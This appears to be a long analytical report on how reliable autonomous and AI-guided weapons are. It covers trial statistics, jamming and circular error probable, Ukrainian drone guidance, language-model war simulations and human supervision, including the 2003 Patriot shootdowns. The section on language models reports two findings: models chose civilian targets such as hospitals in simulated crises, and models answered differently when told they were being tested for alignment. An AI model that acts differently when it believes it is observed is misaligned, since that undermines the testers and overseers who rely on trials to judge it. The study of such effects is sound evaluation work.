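Random errors tend to average out over many weapons, but every copy of the same software shares its fixed faults, as in the example of the 100 strikes on trucks. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this effect in language models that forecast events. Errors by copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. With a correlation of ρ, N copies are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent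 forecasters, so ten copies are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. Ten copies trading in a simulated prediction market were right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single model. If image recognisers behave similarly, having several copies vote on whether a vehicle is a tank would add little protection.

Mixing models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data and similar training methods are possible reasons. But this measure exaggerates how alike the models are. It subtracts the actual outcome from each forecast, so two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular fault.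 Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models can also agree more often than chance predicts without depending on each other, because some questions are hard for everyone. For a munition, a second sensor of a different kind might be a better safeguard than a second model, since radar may not be fooled by paint that fools a camera.

### What clean trials can show

If a weapon fails in a single trial with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

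If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it. An army that then fired 2,000 of the munitions could not rule out around 20 wrong strikes. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so testers would then need about 475 trials to show a rate below 1 percent.

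The trials also have to be independent, and pictures of the same scene are not. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of military vehicles containing 3,316 frames from only 80 videos. If software made no mistakes on any of them, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 0.09 percent counting frames, or about 4 percent counting videos. The second figure is closer to the truth because frames from the same video look much alike.

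Each new variable multiplies the number of trials needed. Five kinds of terrain, four viewing angles and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations, and testing each one 300 times takes 18,000 trials. That many live trials would be too expensive for most weapons. Simulations can run that many, but only under conditions that their programmers thought to include. According to Conn and Bode, common standards for testing military AI do not yet exist, so two armies could report the same failure rate after quite different trials.

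Testers need to test far fewer combinations of conditions for a gun that shoots at missiles over the open sea. Each restriction on where or for how long a weapon operates leaves them fewer conditions to cover, which is a practical reason for such restrictions in addition to the legal ones.

### An enemy who adapts

The 3/n rule treats trials as a random sample of the situations in which the weapon will be used, but an enemy doesn't choose situations at random. Suppose software misreads 1 picture in 10,000, and all the misread pictures share a pattern that someone could paint on canvas. If an enemy discovers and copies the pattern, the failure rate near those canvases could approach 100 percent, even though the testing was honest and the software hasn't changed.

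Enemies mostly want to protect their own tanks. Camouflage that hides a tank wastes munitions but doesn't by itself endanger civilians. But if it hides half the tanks, the attacker may lower the weapon's firing threshold to find them again, and the weapon will then mistake more trucks and buses for tanks. An enemy might also place decoys near houses, or try to provoke a strike on civilians for its propaganda value.

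A good record can mislead people once the enemy interferes. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a hypothetical tank crew about to fire at a building. The enemy has secretly replaced the crew's usually reliable surveillance feed with a false one that warns of civilians in front of the building. By coincidence, civilians are there. The crew has the right belief and good reason to trust the feed, but would have believed the same thing if no civilians had been there. A trial that scored only the outcome would count this as a success.

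Software can sometimes detect that conditions have changed, and a weapon could then hold fire. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines monitors that check whether incoming images differ from the training data, and evaluates them partly by how long they take. Time matters because a munition that needs hundreds of images to detect a change may already have dived at its target.

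### Proof instead of trials

Trials can never cover every situation, so it would be better to prove that a weapon always behaves lawfully. But in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that for some decisions no computer can always be right, even when it has complete information and there is a clear right answer.

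Their argument rests on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong.

Englert and colleagues apply this to a scenario in which armed drones patrol a road full of self-driving vehicles, and terrorists have tampered with some of the autopilots to cause crashes. Each drone must read a vehicle's software and use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. They prove that no algorithm can always tell whether some input would trigger a particular instruction, such as one that causes a crash, even in programs that always finish quickly. In some cases the drone must therefore give a wrong answer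 or none.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on most weapons. Englert and colleagues concede that such cases might be rare and contrived, because the theorem concerns the worst case among infinitely many possible programs. A munition that looks for tanks doesn't have to analyse arbitrary software. Even the drone in the example could avoid killing innocent people if it fired only after finding an input that caused a crash. It would miss some malicious vehicles and search forever for such an input in some innocent ones, but the law of war requires feasible precautions rather than perfect knowledge.

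Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general method can verify every possible AI system, but argue that engineers can build particular systems with guarantees. An ordinary image network performs a fixed number of calculations and always stops. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a computer could in principle check them all, so the problem is decidable. In practice nobody could finish the check, because even a picture of 128 by 128 pixels in 256 shades of grey has 131,072 bits, and the number of possible pictures has more than 39,000 digits.

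The difficulty can return when a program runs a model in a loop until it meets some goal, because the loop may never end. Limiting the number of steps solves this, and a munition also has a physical limit because its fuel runs out.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a much broader conclusion from the halting problem, describing computers as "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". That is too strong, because Turing's theorem only rules out a single method for determining whether any given program will stop. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. The paper's own example of a decidable problem, finding the primes between 1 and 1,000, has an answer that anyone can compute.

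Melo and colleagues also describe a more practical option, a filter that checks each output and replaces an unacceptable one with a safe one. For a weapon, the safe output would usually be to hold fire. Engineers could prove that the software never gives a firing command outside a set of coordinates or after 60 minutes, assuming its position and clock readings are correct. They can't write an equivalent filter for whether a vehicle is a military objective, because nobody has defined that exactly in terms of pixels, so recognition still has to be tested in trials.

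Englert and colleagues recommend formal verification, in which the manufacturer supplies a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof. This avoids the undecidability problem, because checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one for arbitrary software. They oppose autonomous weapons but worry that a government could use their theorem to excuse a wrongful strike as mathematically unavoidable.

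### Field tests of target recognition

Few public tests use real military vehicles, and the recent ones that do mostly examine software not built for weapons. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of widely available object-detection software on recordings from a military site in France and a test range in Norway. The recordings came from a European Defence Fund project and included tanks, armoured carriers, civilian cars and people, sometimes hidden by snow, rain or trees. The software only had to find objects and label each one as a person or a vehicle.

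The best detector had an average precision of 29.3 percent. This measure reflects both missed objects and false alarms, so the figure doesn't mean that the software missed 71 percent of the objects. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10 percent for small objects seen from the air, which is how a vehicle would often appear to a munition. Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities improved results from the air but worsened them from the ground.

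The test was harsh in one respect, since the detectors had trained only on civilian pictures. They sometimes lost marks for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box they drew around it, which would hardly matter in combat. More importantly, the test was also lenient, because it counted both a bus and a tank simply as vehicles. All the aerial pictures came from France and all the ground pictures came from Norway, so the experiment can't separate the effects of viewpoint and location. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military recognition software still needs training on military data.

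The accuracy of image recognition software can vary widely between recordings from the same war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose image model on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. The model had to sort the vehicles into types such as armoured carriers and self-propelled artillery. Its accuracy was 81 percent on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third, varying with the quality of the video. A commander who had seen only the two better results would have badly overestimated the model's accuracy on the third video.

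The sample is small, and the model had no special training for the task. Recognisers built for weapons probably do better, but armed forces seldom publish their results. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often fielded weapons fail, but better evidence that accuracy in one place poorly predicts accuracy in another, which agrees with Shaya's controlled experiment.

Alblas and colleagues also tried to make such failures easier to find. Their method uses one AI model to group test pictures with similar surroundings and another to describe each group in words, so that engineers can see, for instance, that a recogniser fails in snow. The method picked out artificial disturbances in pictures of dogs, but its descriptions of groups of military pictures overlapped. The researchers don't think it is ready to replace human testers.

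### Experiments with language models

Armed forces want language models mainly for planning and decision support, but researchers have also let the models choose targets in simulations. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models now outperform. In each simulation, copies of one model played six fictional countries in an air crisis lasting 14 turns. Each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing a hospital. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten in each of three regions, and counted strikes on civilian targets such as refugee camps, hospitals and residential areas.

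| Model | Mean strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About 67% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About a third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About 17% |

The results were uneven across simulations, which the averages don't show. Gemini's 27 strikes on civilian targets all came from 5 of its 30 simulations. A tester who ran Gemini only five times would have had about a 40 percent chance of seeing no such strike. The estimates are also imprecise, and only the difference between Llama's and Gemini's averages was statistically significant. Drinkall assigned each type of target an estimated number of civilian deaths, and the average for the civilian and dual-use targets that the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

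Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and there were no human players for comparison. Drinkall presents the study as a way to compare models, not as a prediction of how military versions would behave. It provides almost no evidence of how often a tank-hunting munition would hit a bus, since the models received written descriptions and never had to recognise anything. But it shows that a model can choose plainly unlawful targets even when their names make it obvious that they are civilian, and that a few runs without such choices are poor evidence that it won't make them.

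In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945. They scored each model by the share of legal constraints its recommended actions complied with. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 percent, while three small models that can run on a laptop scored 31 to 38.5 percent. Compressing the weakest of them to save memory cut its score from 31 to 7.5 percent. The small models' results matter for weapons that can't rely on a radio link, because those weapons have to carry their own computer. The small models also usually took far longer than the five seconds allowed for a combat decision.

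The exact scores may be biased, because the three language models that did the marking, using checklists written by military lawyers, were also among the nine models under test. But bias in the marking is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 92 to 31 percent.

Language models raise a further problem for testers because they may behave differently when the prompt mentions a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war in 32 scenarios, and collected 12,800 answers. Half the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it, and every model was less willing when told of the test.

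The sentence also changed which factor affected the answers most. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 with it. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and real tests would rarely be identified so explicitly. The result still undermines the assumption that a model will behave in combat as it did in trials, even when no enemy is trying to fool it.

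### What Anthropic said about reliability

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to power fully autonomous weapons but supported partly autonomous ones like those in Ukraine. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons would need proper safeguards, "which don't exist today". He also offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic repeated the point about reliability in a later statement.

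A developer knows more than outsiders about how its models fail, and Anthropic warned about the reliability of its models while the Pentagon was threatening to stop using its products. This makes the warning more credible than a similar one from a company with no business at risk. But it concerns general-purpose models, not the simpler software in a ship's gun or a radar-hunting munition. It also describes the models of February 2026, which newer ones have since surpassed, and gives no error rate for judging whether a later model is reliable enough.

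## Guidance errors and what jamming does to them

A weapon can recognise its target correctly and still hit something else. All weapons miss sometimes, so people who think existing law is enough can fairly ask why a guidance fault should count against autonomous weapons in particular. The answer depends largely on whether the fault only moves the point of impact or also changes what the weapon attacks.

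### Four kinds of error

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy radar that stands 30 metres from a house. Several different errors could put the warhead on the house:

- Wrong target: a person or a recognition program mistakes the house for a military building.
- Wrong coordinates: the planner chooses the radar but gives the weapon the position of the house.
- Scatter: wind, small sensor errors and differences between individual weapons spread the impacts around the aim point in all directions.
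- Steady offset: something shifts every impact the same way, such as a false satellite signal that moves each one 30 metres east.

Only scatter and steady offset are faults in the guidance itself. If someone chooses the wrong target or enters the wrong coordinates, the weapon goes where it was sent, and better guidance makes it more likely to hit the wrong place. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an American kit that turns an unguided bomb into a satellite-guided one, flies to whatever coordinates the crew or the aircraft's sensors have loaded, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38*. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with JDAMs. The U.S. government said planners had confused the embassy with the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

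### Circular error probable

The usual measure of scatter is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the shots should land. The CEP alone doesn't show how far beyond that radius the other half land.

To work that out, engineers usually assume that the scatter is equal in all directions and follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation along each axis, the chance of landing more than r metres from the aim point is e^(−r²/2σ²). The CEP is the distance at which this chance is one half, so it equals about 1.18σ. Substituting it for σ gives a simpler formula:

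Chance of landing more than r metres away = 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

A munition that lands more than 30 metres wide one time in ten therefore has a CEP of about 16 metres.

Small changes in the CEP can greatly change a harm estimate. Suppose houses surround the radar from 30 metres outwards, and a bomb that lands among them kills two people on average. An officer plans to drop 20 bombs.

| CEP | Chance that a bomb lands more than 30 m away | Expected deaths from 20 bombs |
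|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| 20 m | 21% | 8 |
| 30 m | 50% | 20 |

Doubling the CEP from 10 to 20 metres multiplies the expected deaths by more than 100. The target, the warhead and the military advantage are the same in every row, so the CEP alone could determine whether the attack is proportionate.

Jamming can cause a change of this size. The U.S. Air Force says the JDAM has a CEP of 5 metres or less when it receives satellite signals. Without them, the bomb has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the CEP rises to as much as 30 metres. The 30-metre figure applies only to flights of up to 100 seconds, and it assumes the aircraft had a good satellite position to pass to the bomb at release.

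An officer who isn't sure whether the enemy will jam the bomb has to combine the two cases. If the chance of jamming is 30 percent, the chance of a miss of more than 30 metres is about 0.3 × 50 percent = 15 percent. Averaging the two CEPs instead gives 12.5 metres, and using that figure in the formula wrongly lowers the chance of such a miss to 1.8 percent.

The formula is also unreliable for very accurate weapons. With a CEP of 5 metres, it puts the chance of missing by more than 30 metres at about 1 in 70 billion. No bomb is that reliable, because fins can stick and batteries can fail. In trials of more than 450 early JDAMs, the U.S. Air Force recorded 95 percent reliability, so about 1 in 20 failed in some way. Some of these may have been duds that endangered nobody, but malfunctions are much more likely than ordinary scatter to cause a wide miss. An officer who knows only a weapon's CEP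 doesn't know how often it malfunctions or where it goes when it does.

### Why a steady offset escapes the measure

If a false signal shifts every bomb 40 metres east, but the CEP around that new point stays at 5 metres, about 99 percent of the bombs will land more than 30 metres from the radar. Testers who measured only the spread would still call the weapon very accurate, because the bombs land in a tight group.

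Measuring from the radar instead gives a CEP of about 40 metres, which reveals a problem. But the formula then puts the share of bombs landing more than 30 metres from it at 68 percent. That is still too low, because the formula is only valid when the impacts centre on the aim point.

An offset also concentrates the harm, because all 20 bombs land in roughly the same wrong place instead of scattering around the radar. That place may be an empty field or somebody's house, and the officer probably won't know which before launch. Using more bombs doesn't average out the error, just as using more weapons doesn't average out a software fault that every copy shares.

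An offset can be easier to detect than scatter once the first bomb has landed. If a reconnaissance drone shows the impact 40 metres east of the radar, the officer can stop the attack. Correcting the aim instead is riskier, because the enemy may change the false signal before the next bomb falls.

### Guided weapons under jamming in Ukraine

The best public figures on jamming concern Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell that relies on satellite navigation. In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that the shell had been 97 percent reliable and accurate to within 10 metres in pre-war tests.

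Excalibur's record in Ukraine was much worse. According to Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times, confidential Ukrainian reports covered nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, and the hit rate fell from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent in August. A Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal reported a similar fall, from more than 50 percent to below 10 percent, which the Ukrainian assessment attributed to Russian jamming.

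The 6 percent figure is uncertain because the assessment relied on people seeing where the shells landed. According to the Sun Journal article, Ukrainian gunners fired far fewer shells late in the study, and many of those had no observer. But the gunners evidently thought the decline was real. Two artillery commanders said in a New York Times report carried by The Japan Times (2024) that Ukrainian forces had stopped using Excalibur and another American satellite-guided weapon, the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb.

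A hit rate doesn't show where the shells that missed landed. If a hit means landing within 10 metres and all the misses come from scatter, a fall from 55 to 6 percent would mean that the CEP had grown from about 9 metres to 34. But Kyiv Post explained that false signals can also make a weapon miscalculate its position and drift off course. That offset could be much larger than 34 metres and produce the same low hit rate, which matters to someone living 200 metres from the target.

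These figures are more than three years old, and both sides have since changed their equipment and tactics. No comparable hit rates for satellite-guided weapons in 2025 or 2026 appear to be public, but more recent reports suggest that jamming still sends such weapons off course. *Russia's Glide Bombs Are No Longer Precise*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet United24 Media, described Ukrainian jamming of Russian glide bombs, which have wings and satellite guidance. A combatant's claims about its own success deserve some suspicion, but The EurAsian Times reported that several Russian bloggers also said the bombs had become less effective.

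Western bombs such as the JDAM have backup navigation for when GPS is jammed, but it allows a CEP up to six times as large as GPS guidance does. United24 Media also claimed that this backup keeps them accurate under heavy jamming, which is true only by comparison with the Russian bombs. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described leaked 2023 documents in which American officials feared that jamming was making some longer-range JDAMs miss. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just figured out how to jam American and French smart bombs* later relayed a Forbes report that Russia had brought in new equipment against these weapons.

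Jamming has become foreseeable, and this is its most important result for the law of war. An officer who fired an Excalibur near houses in early 2023 could perhaps have relied on the American test results, but not by that autumn if the officer knew the hit rate was falling. Officers have to estimate harm using the weapon's accuracy under the jamming they expect. The war crimes judges who ruled on the rockets fired at Zagreb took a similar view of known inaccuracy.

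Jamming protects the target but not necessarily civilians, because a diverted bomb still explodes somewhere. An army whose guided shells stop working may also switch to unguided ones and fire many more of them. DOT&E assessed that gunners needed fewer Excalibur guided shells than standard ones in complex urban terrain.

### Guidance by camera

A weapon that steers by camera doesn't need a satellite signal for its final approach. Ukraine has fitted many small attack drones with such guidance. Typically, the pilot flies the drone by radio until a target comes into view, selects the target on the screen and hands control to software, which tracks the target and steers the drone into it even if jamming has cut the radio link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition, because a person has chosen the target.

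The most quoted figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS. It put drones' success rate at 10 to 20 percent without onboard guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. At the midpoints of those ranges, a drone misses on average nearly six times for every hit without guidance and once for every three hits with it.

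CSIS took these figures from interviews with people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies. Several of them agreed on the figures, but some of the companies sell the guidance, and agreement between interviewees is weaker evidence than trial records. Front-line operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software, so an expert gains much less from it than a beginner.

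Success was also loosely defined. Operators expected the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", so it would probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point. That may be enough to disable a tank in a field, but it is a worrying standard if the tank is parked against an apartment block. One company, ZIR System, claimed a precision of about 90 centimetres for its product. That figure presumably describes attacks in which the software kept track of the target, and civilians may be in more danger from attacks in which it did not.

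The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was less encouraging. It found that both countries had trouble getting drones with machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025. Russia's Lancet-3 drones reportedly had glitches in their autonomous lock-on. Both armies turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. The cable limits a drone's range, but it counters jamming without removing the pilot.

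By 2026 the technology had improved enough for Ukraine to compare products in official trials. That spring, some new drone designs completed a full set of tests in which they struck targets up to 25 kilometres away under several types of electronic warfare, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*. (Brave1 is the government's defence innovation programme.)

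A larger comparison followed in September, and the ministry described it in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and finish the attack with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six hit the vehicle at least twice and passed.

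The trial is better evidence than interviews because every company faced the same task and the ministry set the pass mark. But three attempts are too few to establish a hit rate. A drone that hits 60 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of scoring at least two hits in three. If all seven products hit at that rate, there would be about a 23 percent chance that six or more passed. The result is compatible with the 70 to 80 percent that CSIS reported, but also with a considerably lower rate. In its account, the ministry mentions neither jamming nor civilian vehicles that the software might have followed by mistake.

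The ministry also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The increase shows how fast the technology is spreading, but not that the drones became more accurate, since an army that launches ten times as many drones with the same success rate will also make ten times as many successful strikes.

None of these figures measure harm to civilians. A drone that loses its radio link and falls into a field, usually harming no one, counts as a failure, and so does one whose software switches from an army truck to the van behind it, which may kill civilians. Camera guidance could therefore raise the success rate by preventing many harmless failures while adding a few dangerous ones. To tell how much the guidance protects civilians, researchers would have to record what each unsuccessful drone hit.

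### After the signal is lost

The effect of jamming depends greatly on whether a person has chosen the target before the signal is lost. If the pilot has already selected an armoured vehicle, onboard guidance will probably take the drone to it, and without that guidance the drone may crash somewhere nobody chose. Letting the drone continue is then often safer, because autonomy reduces an ordinary kind of inaccuracy. The pilot can no longer call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle, but gunners can't recall a shell in flight either.

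If the weapon is still searching, it next chooses a target itself. Ukraine's Hornet drones may come close to this. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites an expert at the defence publisher Janes, who said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human still makes the decision to strike. Both accounts can be true if a person approves each target, or if the "decision" means the launch. The Hornet would be an autonomous weapon only in the second case.

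An error in position is much more serious for a weapon that searches for its targets. Suppose an officer allows a munition to attack tanks inside a square of countryside 10 kilometres wide, after checking that few civilians are there. A false signal shifts the munition's estimate of its position by 2 kilometres, so it searches a square 2 kilometres too far east. One-fifth of that square lies outside the area the officer checked. A geofence wouldn't help if it relied on the same false position, because it would shift by the same distance.

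If a guidance error puts the munition 2 kilometres off course, it may find a real enemy tank beside a crowded market, even if it recognises every vehicle perfectly. The tank is a lawful target, but the officer estimated civilian harm for a different place. The same error would also be dangerous with an ordinary bomb, but the bomb would hit whatever was at the wrong point. The munition may search a whole area that nobody assessed, and if it can strike repeatedly, it may find several targets there.

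The ICRC's comparison with satellite-guided bombs is useful, but the officer's task is harder with a weapon that searches for targets. An officer dropping a JDAM has to know how the bomb behaves without satellite signals, and the Air Force can supply a CEP for that. With a weapon that searches, the officer also needs to know whether it will detect an error in its position, what it will do next, and what it might find in the places where it could end up.

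Experts discussed part of this problem at a meeting described in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). One participant asked what would happen if an army mounted an automatic anti-rocket defence on an unmanned vehicle and the vehicle then lost contact with its operator. A speaker replied that nobody should use such a system where communications are unreliable, and that an operator who let it carry on would be accountable. Armies in Ukraine now want onboard guidance because communications are unreliable, so that advice would rule out such guidance where they need it most.

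Another speaker at the ICRC meeting said jamming and lost communications could cause accidental attacks. A third opposed an early ban because it would hamper research into making weapons more precise and better at telling targets apart. The Ukrainian evidence gives both speakers some support. Onboard guidance probably helps a drone hit the vehicle its pilot chose, but we can infer little from that about how safely a drone would choose its own target after a long flight without contact. In September 2026, an expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or to its own side.

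Designers can reduce this danger by having the weapon check its position in more than one way and hold fire when the results disagree. Some weapons already limit the harm from their misses. An American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases uses rounds that destroy themselves if they don't hit anything, as another speaker told the ICRC meeting. But jamming alone would stop a munition that holds fire whenever its position checks disagree. An army under pressure will be tempted to let it attack anyway, even though the munition may no longer be in the place for which harm was estimated.

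## Whether human supervisors catch the errors

A person watching an autonomous weapon might notice that it has picked the wrong vehicle or strayed into the wrong area, and stop it. The ICRC wants users to be able to intervene wherever feasible, and the Pentagon's directive requires designs that leave room for human judgement. If a weapon picks the wrong target 2 percent of the time and its supervisor catches half of those mistakes, it will still strike the wrong target 1 percent of the time. A supervisor who sees only the weapon's own sensor data may catch far fewer.

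### Approving, watching and setting limits

A supervisor can approve each strike beforehand, watch a weapon that strikes on its own and stop it if necessary, or set limits before activating it. A weapon that needs approval for every target is not autonomous. Some weapons can operate with or without that approval. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, fires only when an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s.

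| Form of supervision | What the supervisor must see | What the supervisor must understand | What the supervisor needs time to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | The target and its surroundings, preferably from a second source | Why the software chose this target and how it tends to fail | Check the target, weigh the civilian harm and refuse if necessary |
| Watching with power to stop | Each strike the weapon is about to make | What the weapon will do if nobody intervenes | Notice a mistake and stop the weapon before impact |
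| Setting limits in advance | Where civilians are and where they may go during the mission | What could trigger the weapon anywhere within the limits | Study the area and plan before activation |

Inattention is less dangerous when a supervisor must approve each strike than when they only watch, because a weapon that needs approval won't strike if the supervisor dozes off.

Limits set in advance require no action from the supervisor during the attack, so they suit weapons that act within seconds. At the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting, a speaker described C-RAM, the American guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells over military bases. The guns' computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and calculates where the guns may fire. The commander can also switch them off at any time. Asked whether anyone could realistically intervene at that speed, a speaker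 replied only that the system runs for limited periods. There had been no reports of civilian harm in 11 years. That is encouraging, but mortar shells are easy to distinguish from most civilian aircraft.

Human approval can also be an empty formality. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation which told the Geneva talks that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation added that automation can itself put human judgement into effect.

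### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault the aircraft's crew didn't know about, most likely a loss of power. The Patriot crew had little else to check because their communications equipment was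 still on its way from the United States. They reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The inquiry also blamed the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and should have been much narrower given what Iraq was known to have. US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew had followed the rules and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

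After that, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before a launch. The second shootdown happened on 2 April, with this safeguard in place. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile there, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

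Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, that their matching reports made them "increasingly confident", and that the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley, who led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, offers an explanation for the false track, which the official summary did not, though more than a decade after the event. In both accounts, a check that should have caught the error failed. If the same interference misled both batteries' radars, their agreement was very weak evidence that they were tracking a missile.

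An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight, but Central Command decided that no discipline was warranted. Hawley thought the recommendation showed hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same month. If a system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on 1 sortie in 10,000, it would raise about 4 false alarms alongside 9 real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The Patriot actually shot down two friendly aircraft in those 41,000 sorties. For someone deciding whether to fire, the relevant figure is the share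 of engagements that were mistaken, which by Hawley's count was 2 of 11, or 18 percent.

The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful that operators can use it well, because people are very poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". Hawley still accepts automatic fire against a large salvo of missiles, because the salvo would overwhelm human operators.

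The Army later taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But in 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still found their training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents continued to occur in trials, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

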